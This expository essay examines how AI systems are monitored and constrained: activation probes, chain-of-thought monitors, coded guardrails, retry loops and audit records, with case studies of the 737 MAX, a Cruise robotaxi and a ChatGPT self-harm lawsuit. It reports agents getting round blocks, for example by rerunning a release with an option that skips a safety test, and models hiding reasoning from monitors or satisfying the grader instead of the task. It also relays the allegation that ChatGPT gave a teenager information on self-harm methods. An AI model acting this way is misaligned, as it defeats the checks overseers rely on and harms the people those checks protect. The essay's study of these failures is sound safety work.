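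The probe selected for further tests is more complicated than a linear one. It passes the activations through a small neural network, computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as its score. An engineer could perhaps use this to find out which passage set off the flag, but not why.

How the researchers set the threshold is much easier to follow. They chose the value that minimised a weighted total of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks and 25 times as much as false alarms on legitimate security questions. People can dispute those weights, as they can dispute a glucose threshold. But nobody can say exactly what the probe's score measures, whereas a glucose reading measures the concentration of sugar in the blood.

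Anthropic's system covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe follows every exchange while the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is writing its answer. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, itself a language model, examines the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

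Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on real traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with the 0.38% that the earlier version had refused. The new design needed about 40 times less compute than running one large classifier on everything.

The formula is among the simplest in this field, but both of its inputs come from opaque models. The probe uses activations from every layer because it performed worse with fewer. The classifiers' training examples came from a "constitution", a written description of what the system should allow and forbid. As with Oswald's learned preconditions, that document shows only what Anthropic tried to teach the monitor.

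Neither company has published a rule for predicting which requests its probe will flag. Both rely on measured error rates, testing by people who try to defeat the system, and a second model for doubtful cases. London would probably accept this if the tests cover the traffic the monitor handles in use, but that is hard to achieve. Kramár and colleagues found that probes could do much worse when prompts differed from the training examples, for instance in length, and that no single design was best on every type of prompt.

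### Monitors that read written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives overseers a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, but calls the method imperfect and possibly fragile. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are now commonly used to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both.

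Written reasoning appears to offer what a probe can't, an account of how the policy reached its decision. If the account is accurate, it should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model a question, for example whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and collected its answer and its explanation. Other models then predicted how the first model would answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

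$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that models have some access to their own workings. The conclusions held when the researchers used chains of thought instead of explanations written for the user. Such explanations provide more evidence about how a model acts than a trigger does, but even with the best ones, about two-thirds of the wrong predictions remained.

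Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, every predictor that had the explanation got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved. Someone who took the stated principle at face value would have confidently predicted that it would not swerve.

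Mayne's questions had two possible answers and tidy lists of facts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied a similar test, on open-ended prompts, to mistakes and the unusual behaviour that overseers most want to understand. The results were less encouraging, as explanations from two Qwen models did not improve predictions. After extra training, the models' explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

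A written step can also be false when the answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on grade-school mathematics, where a program can check each step, and found that correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, more often on harder problems. The experiment included no incentive to hide anything.

Access to a model's reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a monitor can judge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three language models to grade another model's analyses of security flaws in code as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On the main model tested, it agreed with human graders 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have reached by giving every analysis the most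 common grade. Across three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A second human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the first, so the task was possible.

In another of their experiments, a monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show that the reasoning contributed anything. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared monitors that read the reasoning with probes on the model's activations on a similar problem, detecting whether a model had relied on a hint. A probe on the activations at the answer performed most consistently, though nobody could read the rule it used. Monitors that read the reasoning could match it in mathematics, where reliance on the hint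 showed up as a mismatch in the working.

These measurements may also go out of date. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they improve, though it calls its measures imperfect. Taylor and colleagues tested new models before release and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Additional training may partly reverse the trend. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), it made the written reasoning of several models a better guide to their behaviour on three safety benchmarks. Developers would have to choose to do that training and to repeat the measurements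 for each new model.

### What a flag establishes

When a monitor raises a flag, we can be certain only that its score exceeded the threshold. The chance that the stated harm was present depends on how common that harm is. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected caught about nine in ten short attack prompts in their tests and wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary ones. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million prompts, the probe would then flag about 90 of the 100 attacks and about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about one flag in 80 would be correct. This is a strong reason for a second check before refusing anyone.

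Some flags don't refer to a particular harm. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built a detector from sparse-autoencoder features using only safe examples. It groups those examples by similarity and flags any input far from the nearest group. Such a detector might catch a kind of attack that nobody has labelled yet, but its flag means only that the input is unusual. It was also less accurate than a conventional probe trained on both safe and unsafe examples. On Llama 3, it ranked a random unsafe input above a random safe one about 94% of the time, compared with 97% for the probe.

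A flag reveals even less about what the model would have done. Like the insulin trigger, it explains only why the system stepped in. Kramár and colleagues studied only the user's prompts, so their probe can flag a request that Gemini would have refused anyway. Anthropic's monitor also follows the answer as the model writes it, which is closer to observing the policy, but if the system stops the answer, nobody sees the rest of it.

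A different part of the system determines what happens after a monitor raises a flag. UK AISI describes monitoring as a way to trigger automatic safeguards or human review, and either can work well or badly regardless of how good the monitor is. For an agent that uses software tools, the next step may be a rule that blocks a particular action. There may also be no next step, as with chatbots that flagged that a user was in danger and kept talking.

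## Can checking each action replace an explanation of the policy?

An airline might use a language model as a customer-service agent that can look up and cancel bookings and issue vouchers by calling functions in the airline's software. An action check inspects each call before it runs.

The insulin trigger limits when the network has control but doesn't limit the dose. An action check, by contrast, applies in every situation and blocks certain actions, regardless of why the policy chose them. It can make an opaque policy safer, but it doesn't make the policy easier to explain.

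### An instruction and a precondition

Suppose the airline never cancels a booking once the passenger has flown part of it. Developers often put such a rule in the *prompt*, the written instructions the model receives along with the conversation. A customer then writes that they missed their flight and want their money back, although the airline's records show that they took it. The model usually refuses, but the rule is only one of many pieces of text that affect its output, and a persuasive customer or a long conversation may lead it to call the cancellation function anyway. The function then cancels the booking because it doesn't check whether the flight has left. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found that an agent could make this mistake in τ²-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service conversations.

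The airline could instead make the rule a precondition in the function's own code:

```
def cancel_booking(booking_id):
    booking = database.find(booking_id)
    if any(flight.departed for flight in booking.flights):
        return "Blocked: part of this booking has been flown"
    database.cancel(booking)
```

The model can still call this function, but for a flown booking the last line never runs. The test uses the airline's database, not the conversation, so the customer's story makes no difference. Unlike shielding, the rule needs no model of what will happen next, because the cancellation is itself the harm. It does, however, need accurate flight records, and it fails if the agent has another way to cancel, such as a general tool for editing bookings.

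The precondition fully explains why the cancellation didn't go through, but not why the agent tried to cancel or why it then offered the customer a $200 voucher rather than an apology. If no rule covers vouchers, the agent can use them to give away about the same amount of money.

### How many requirements can become rules?

Researchers call these protections *guardrails*. A *symbolic* guardrail is ordinary code that applies a stated rule, so people can work out in advance what it will block. A *neural* guardrail uses a trained model to judge the action. This may cover more cases, but it can't guarantee the result.

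Hong's team at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, for the security and safety of AI agents. In 61% of them, the agent received no safety requirements and had to rely on common sense. Another 24% stated only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe". So 85% stated no requirement that anyone could verify from the agent's actions. In one benchmark for sales software, the agent was supposed to refuse a question about a customer lead on privacy grounds but answer an almost identical one, and no single rule could satisfy both expectations.

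Only seven benchmarks stated verifiable requirements, and the five whose rules applied across tasks all tested agents with a narrow job. An airline can list what its booking agent must never do, but it's much harder to write such a list for an assistant that can run any program on someone's computer.

The researchers then examined each requirement in three benchmarks. Rules could enforce 74% of the requirements: 42 of 51 in τ²-bench, 17 of 18 in CAR-bench, which tests voice assistants in cars, and 34 of 57 in MedAgentBench, which tests assistants for medical records. Of the enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple measures, such as comparing a call with the database, rejecting a malformed call, making the user confirm, or showing a fixed message. The other five needed software that tracks the order of actions or the movement of data.

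The 74% depends heavily on the medical benchmark, which had no safety policy, so the researchers had language models generate one. In the two benchmarks with existing policies, rules could enforce 59 of 69 requirements, or 86%. Neither figure shows what share of a real company's requirements could be enforced in code, but both suggest that developers skip many easy checks.

### What the rules prevented

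Hong and colleagues next ran agents with and without the rules. In both conditions, the prompt contained the full policy.

| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (τ²-bench) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline (τ²-bench) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
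| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, user seeks a violation | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

In a version of the medical test where the agent wrote its own database requests, the violation rates were higher, at 39% for ordinary tasks and 78% when the user sought a violation.

With guardrails, the violation rate was zero in every test by design, because the software rejected every call that broke a coded rule and the count excluded requirements the rules didn't cover. The completion rates are more informative. They rose in every comparison, although many people expect guardrails to get in an agent's way. The increases on the airline tasks could be due to chance, but those for the car assistant and medical records are unlikely to be.

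In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result with five smaller models on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks. They wrote 45 rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that the guardrail allows an action only when the rules do. Completion was 72.7% without the guardrail and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found far fewer violations than Hong's team did. In about 1,400 runs without the guardrail, they identified at least 33 forbidden calls that had gone through and changed something. Hong's count was probably higher partly because it included any task that set off a check, even when the agent just couldn't supply information the check needed.

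Stricter limits can interfere much more with an agent's work. In a separate test of resistance to attacks, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required changing data. The limit protects people partly by preventing the agent from doing its job.

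A check also needs facts that the agent can't make up. One of Hong's rules has the agent supply a customer ID, which the software compares with the ID on the ticket. An agent could pass by copying the ID from the ticket, unless something else confirms who the customer is. Sankar's software takes such facts from the database and its own log. But it also has to check whether the customer agreed to a change, and in the experiments it relied on a language model's answer, which was sometimes wrong. The proof covers what the software does with a record of consent, but doesn't show that the customer actually consented.

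### What the other 26% have in common

Hong and colleagues sort the requirements that rules couldn't enforce into four groups. Some concern the agent's manner, such as a medical assistant staying neutral. Some forbid the agent to state anything that didn't come from the user or the agent's tools. Others require a procedure, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip. The rest depend on common sense, such as not offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

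Most of these requirements depend on what words mean. Code can look up a flight's status in a database, but no database field records whether a sentence is neutral, whether the evidence supports it, or whether "I had to sleep at the airport" is a request for money. Code can check these only after something, usually another language model, has interpreted the words.

Developers can sometimes replace the requirement with one that code can test. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". Anyone can predict what this rule will do, but it would refuse a customer who wrote "you owe me for the hotel". The airline would have a guarantee, but for a different requirement from the one it started with.

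Procedures are more promising, because software can enforce the order of tool calls even if it can't enforce the order of questions in a conversation. *MENTOR* (2026) does this with formal rules about which steps must come before others, and it blocks an agent from finishing while a required step is missing. Since tasks and some tool results are in ordinary language, it uses a language model to label them first. The rules are exact, but the labels they rely on may be wrong, as with Suh's office programs.

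Checks on tool calls also miss harm in the agent's reply. In Sankar's tests, attacks meant to put harmful content in the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones. In the medical tests, an agent could ignore a patient's allergies in its advice without making a forbidden call.

### After a block

A block rarely ends the task. The software usually tells the agent what was wrong, and the agent tries again. *Sapien* (2026), which writes a new set of rules for each task, sends denials back to the agent so that the user doesn't have to deal with them. But the agent's next action comes from the same opaque policy as the blocked one.

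Based on the records of their experiments, Hong's team suggest that completion rose because of this feedback. An agent that would have finished with a wrong action was told which requirement it had broken, and it often found a permitted way to do the task. Sankar and colleagues measured the effect directly. When the software reported only that a call had not run, agents later met the missing requirement and completed the blocked action in 5.5% of cases. When it also named the rule and gave a hint, they did so in 9.1%. These rates are low partly because many blocked actions, such as cancelling a flight that has already flown, should never succeed.

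*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests retries with an agent that operates a desktop computer. Its tasks are ordinary ones that the agent could already do, each with an added hazard. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains history from other sites that the agent should leave alone. A neural guardrail reads the user's request, the current screen and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If the guardrail blocks the action, it gives a short reason and the agent proposes another from the same screen. The run ends after three blocked proposals in a row.

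Without the guardrail, the agent completed 28 of 45 tasks safely (62.2%) and 17 unsafely (37.8%). With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely (33.3%), and the guardrail ended the other two runs. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded without it. Feedback could not help much because the guardrail often failed to detect the danger. In a broader test, it labelled 79.9% of actions correctly, but only half of the actions from tasks with added hazards.

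Retries also give a fallible check more chances to make a mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a neural guardrail for the company's programming agent. It stops the agent and turns to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it missed 17%. Suppose an agent kept proposing such actions and the guardrail missed each one independently. The probability that at least one of three got through would be

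$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^3 \approx 43\%$$

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which the guardrail missed 11% of planted dangerous commands, which would give about 30%. Both figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary use, because the agent often follows the feedback's instruction to find a safer approach. A symbolic rule doesn't have this weakness, since it produces the same result however often the agent repeats the same call in the same circumstances.

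But the agent may try something different instead of repeating the call. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The guardrail blocked the second attempt, which was much more dangerous than the first. In another case, a safety test stopped an agent from releasing some software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the test. Someone who knew only why the first attempt had failed could not have predicted either choice.

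Repeated feedback can also train an agent to satisfy the check without solving the problem. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and receives the reasons for each rejection. Wahi warns that such a loop can "converge on the grader rather than on the task", and limits it to three attempts. In Wahi's design, a model's approval can't override a rejection by a mechanical rule. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) also limits retries. When they run out, it blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history.

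Software can sometimes choose the next attempt itself. Sankar's system found a small correction for 88 of 252 calls that the rules had blocked because of a wrong value, and proved that the rules allowed each corrected call. Most of these corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran this search on old records, so no agent has yet used the corrections, but using one would replace an unexplained choice by the policy with a readable one.

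### When permitted actions add up to harm

The main objection to checking actions one at a time is that each may be harmless while the sequence isn't. In an example from *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), a company lets its agent spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. The agent makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each passes the $100 check, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

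Attackers can exploit this by splitting a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier rule-based system, AgentSpec, did not react to such attacks because each call satisfied the rule that applied to it.

The problem with the purchases is easy to fix. The check adds the proposed amount to what the agent has already spent that day and blocks the purchase if the total exceeds $250. But *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that when several agents share a budget, the total can change between the check and the payment. If a team has spent $180 and two agents each propose a $70 purchase at the same moment, both may pass, bringing the team's total to $320. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the money when it approves a purchase.

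Other rules concern the sequence of events. Sankar's rules can require that an event has happened before, that it happened at the previous relevant step, or that a condition has held ever since some event. For example, a rule can allow the agent to change an order only after looking it up. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses similar rules to test whether agents follow a whole procedure, not just whether each call is correct. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), a basic logic of past events can't add up numbers, so a spending limit needs a richer language than a rule about sequence does.

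Rules over sequences still cover only the sequences that someone thought of. *Information-flow control* is more general. The software labels data by where it came from and how sensitive it is, and the labels stay with the data as the agent uses it. A rule might forbid sending anything labelled as a customer record to an outside address. If the agent read the record, summarised it, saved the summary and attached it to an email to that address three steps later, the check would still block the email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that this approach can also stop untrusted text, such as instructions hidden on a web page, from influencing a sensitive action.

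The labels are hard to manage when data passes through a language model, because anything the model writes after reading a customer record might depend on that record. If the software labels all of it as sensitive, the agent may soon be unable to send anything to anyone. *APPA* (2026) tries to solve this by giving blocked agents approved ways to continue. In its tests, agents kept between 64.2% and 91% of their usefulness, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded runs. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 0.23% for runs like those in the test.

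If the software labels less, it may miss a leak. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) note that information can survive a complete rewording, affect a decision without appearing in the text, or return from the agent's memory in a later session. Their method detects more of these flows than an earlier system, but it analyses them after the run, so it can't block them.

### Keeping a record

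No set of rules will anticipate every harmful sequence of actions, so an organisation must also be able to find out afterwards what its agent did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for a usable record. The record must show what the agent did, in what context, whether each action complied with the rules, and who or what was responsible, and it must be protected against later changes.

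Their example is an agent that emails a customer. The record shows that the agent read customer data and sent the message. It omits that a check blocked an earlier version, the agent changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the second attempt. An investigator with only this record can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the check.

A missing detail can also make it impossible to determine whether the agent broke a rule. If the rule requires a person's approval and the software never records approvals, thousands of other entries won't show whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues count this as a separate result, "undecidable", so that nobody mistakes a lack of evidence for compliance.

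The added delay is a weak reason not to keep such records. Software that checked each call and wrote a signed entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes at least a second to respond. The software also blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, the researchers were testing software they had built themselves, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. Their method also covers only rules that a machine can check, so it leaves out much the same requirements as symbolic guardrails do.

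Even a complete record would not explain the policy. The airline's record might show that its agent offered a $200 voucher right after the software blocked a cancellation, and that no rule prohibited the offer, but it would not show why the agent chose a voucher. If the agent did the same in 40 other conversations, though, the airline would have good reason to add a limit on vouchers, even if nobody could explain the agent's choice.

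## When has a clear trigger led to harm that it did not reveal?

An airline that finds 40 unexplained vouchers in its records can add a limit before it loses much money. With other systems, the first sign of a missing limit has been a death or serious injury. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a robotaxi accident in San Francisco and a teenager's suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT all involved triggers that can be stated in a sentence, but much of the harm, or alleged harm, came from what the systems did after they were triggered.

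These cases are less clear-cut than the insulin example. The aircraft ran fixed code that its engineers could read, so there was no learned policy to explain, and its trigger fired on a false sensor reading. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision it had detected. The facts of the third case are still disputed in court.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual conditions, such as near a stall, they make the pilot's control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder on the column.

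According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020), this happened only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. A sensor like a small weather vane measures that angle. This trigger is about as easy to understand as the insulin threshold.

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because a workshop had miscalibrated it. The aircraft had a second, working sensor, but MCAS used only the faulty one, so it pushed the nose down during a normal climb. The pilots used a switch to trim the nose back up, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on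 board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, and all 157 people on board died.

The pilots' own corrections kept restarting MCAS. The size of each movement depended on the angle of attack and the airspeed, but not on where the stabiliser already was. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser by $m$ degrees each time and the pilots move it back by $r$ degrees. After $n$ activations, it is out of position by

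$$d_n = n(m - r)$$

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, gives 2.5 degrees as the largest single movement. If the pilots undid 2 degrees of each movement, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five activations and 4 degrees after eight. Pilots can offset some of this by pulling on the column, which moves the elevators, the hinged panels behind the stabiliser. After several activations, the elevators alone were not enough.

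MCAS therefore had a limit on each movement but no useful limit on the total, like a purchasing agent with a cap on each purchase but none on the day's spending.

### What pilots and regulators knew

Boeing's engineers knew how MCAS worked, but most pilots had never heard of it because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system after the company extended it to lower speeds. A jury later acquitted the only one of the two who stood trial.

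The crew also lacked a warning that might have helped. Boeing meant every 737 MAX to display a message when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. But the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not bought for this jet.

Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure if the stabiliser began to move by itself. Pilots now had a description of the fault and instructions for dealing with it. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not change the software, even assuming that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The second crash came three months after that estimate, which a congressional inquiry later published.

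To test whether pilots could cope with an MCAS malfunction, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would. The NTSB found in 2019 that these tests did not reproduce the faults that could make MCAS act wrongly, such as a false angle-of-attack reading. Such a reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off alerts about unreliable airspeed and altitude. The test pilots therefore had only a moving stabiliser to deal with, while the accident crews also had to work out which of several warnings to believe. The congressional inquiry reported that, in a 2012 simulation, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic.

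People still disagree about how much the crews contributed to the crashes. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew switched it off too, but they had left the engines at takeoff power, and at that speed they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They then appear to have turned the stabiliser's power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures in place at the time.

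The NTSB may well be right about what a crew could have done. But a design that needs a surprised crew to take the correct steps in time will sometimes kill people, as the FAA's estimate implied. The FAA eventually required that safe flight after a stabiliser fault not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure, which makes sense whichever side is right about the pilots.

### Fixing the trigger and limiting the movement

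The revised MCAS changes all three of the features that combined in the crashes.

| Feature | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A high reading from one sensor | Software compares both sensors and prevents activation if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| When it can start again | Five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switch | Only after the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
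| How far it can move the stabiliser | By a further step each time, wherever the stabiliser is | Only to a point where the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone |

The first two changes concern when MCAS acts, and according to the FAA, Boeing initially focused on these activation and reset rules. By late March 2019, after the second crash, Boeing's public description of the update also included the limit on movement. The FAA then examined the wider system that MCAS belonged to. This revealed a very rare computer fault that could also move the stabiliser wrongly, so Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight computers and shuts down erroneous commands. Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures, and the FAA required new pilot training.

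The clear trigger helped somewhat, at least for people who were allowed to see it. An engineer who saw that MCAS depended on one sensor could have asked what would happen if that sensor failed. But a pilot who knew only that MCAS responded to a high angle of attack would have had no reason to expect repeated movements during a normal climb.

Explaining the policy would not have been enough either. MCAS met the usual standard for an interpretable component, since engineers could work out its response to any set of inputs. But they could see the danger only by tracing the code through several cycles with a false reading and a pilot counteracting the system. Readable code makes that analysis possible, which is an advantage over a neural network, but it does not ensure that anyone does the analysis.

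The authority limit offers the most direct protection. In the formula for expected harm, comparing two sensors reduces the probability of a false trigger, but both sensors could fail in the same way. The limit reduces the average harm when a false trigger occurs. A false activation of MCAS would still alarm the crew, but they could hold the nose up by pulling on the column. Software can still override pilots successfully, as Auto GCAS has done on the F-16.

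### The Cruise robotaxi

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the software's two main responses to a collision. The car would often pull over out of traffic, but would sometimes stay where it was, depending on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked hard and steered right, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. The software had correctly detected a collision but classified it as a side impact. The taxi then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

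Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's feet and lower legs had stayed in view of one of the car's cameras throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person or keep track of them. The dragging ended when a second gate, unrelated to detecting people, stopped the car again. It was triggered by abnormal wheel motion, which the software treated as a mechanical fault.

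The written rule for choosing between stopping and pulling over looks sensible. Stopping in a traffic lane can cause another crash, and by the summer of 2023 San Francisco's fire department was complaining about robotaxis that blocked its engines. Someone who read "pull over after a minor side collision" would probably have approved it. To find the danger, they would have had to ask what the car would do if a person was underneath it and the software had misclassified the crash as a minor side collision.

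### What Cruise told regulators

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to examine its conduct, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before a meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles the day after the crash. Cruise's employees at the meeting planned to play a video of the whole event instead of describing it. Connection problems interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, also omitted the dragging.

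A regulator could have correctly learned from these accounts that a human driver hit the pedestrian first, and that the taxi braked and then hit her. The accounts explained what triggered the taxi's response but omitted the response itself, which injured her further.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company stopped its driverless cars across the country. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. The recall report from a month after the crash states that the taxi pulled the woman forward. But its chronology lists the 3 October meetings with officials without mentioning what Cruise had failed to tell them.

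### A rare combination

The recall covered the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise updated the part that classifies collisions and chooses a response, and reported that the taxi would have stayed still on 2 October with the new version. The update corrects the classification in one kind of crash, but the recall report does not describe any new limit on how far a car may move after the software misclassifies a collision in some other way.

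After three weeks of reviewing driving records and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver by then. At the estimated rates, the expected number of such collisions over that distance is between 0.05 and 0.5, and the probability of at least one is

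$$1 - e^{-0.05} \approx 5\% \quad \text{to} \quad 1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 39\%$$

So even a company that carefully reviewed all its driverless miles would probably have found no example before October. By the rule of three, five million miles without such a collision would only have shown, at 95% confidence, that the rate was below about one per 1.7 million miles. Cruise made its own estimate of the collision rate after an accident that was already damaging its business, so the true rate may have been higher.

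Driving more miles was therefore a poor way to find this problem. Engineers could have staged it instead, by putting a dummy under the car in a simulation or on a test track and giving the software the wrong collision type. Testers would have to examine the response separately from the trigger and assume that the trigger's classification will sometimes be wrong, but they would not need an explanation of how a neural network recognises pedestrians.

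An authority limit could also have prevented the dragging. For example, a rule could require the car to stay still after any collision until a remote worker has checked the cameras and given permission. The rule would apply to side and frontal impacts alike, so the classification error would not have mattered. Permission would have to come before the car moved, because a remote worker would have had very little time to notice the problem and intervene afterward. If the taxi accelerated steadily to 7.7 miles per hour over 20 feet, the dragging lasted about three and a half seconds.

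Such a rule would leave more cars stopped in traffic after trivial bumps. On a fast road that could be the greater danger, so a designer might reasonably allow exceptions there. On a city street with slow traffic, checking whether someone is under the car seems worth blocking a lane. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so there is little driverless mileage for judging the fix Cruise chose.

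### Messages flagged for self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after using ChatGPT for about seven months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the company's monitoring software scored every message and image he sent for signs of self-harm as the conversations took place.

According to the parents' complaint, the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The complaint also alleges that the system had recorded their son's age. Yet the system never stopped a conversation, and the parents allege that ChatGPT went on to give their son information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

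If these allegations are accurate, the monitor's trigger was met hundreds of times, but the monitor only recorded flags and left the chatbot in control. The parents argue that OpenAI could have done more, because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text and some kinds of image.

On his last night, Adam uploaded a photograph of his preparations. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored it as 0% for self-harm risk. A rule that stopped the conversation only when the latest message had a high score would not have stopped it then.

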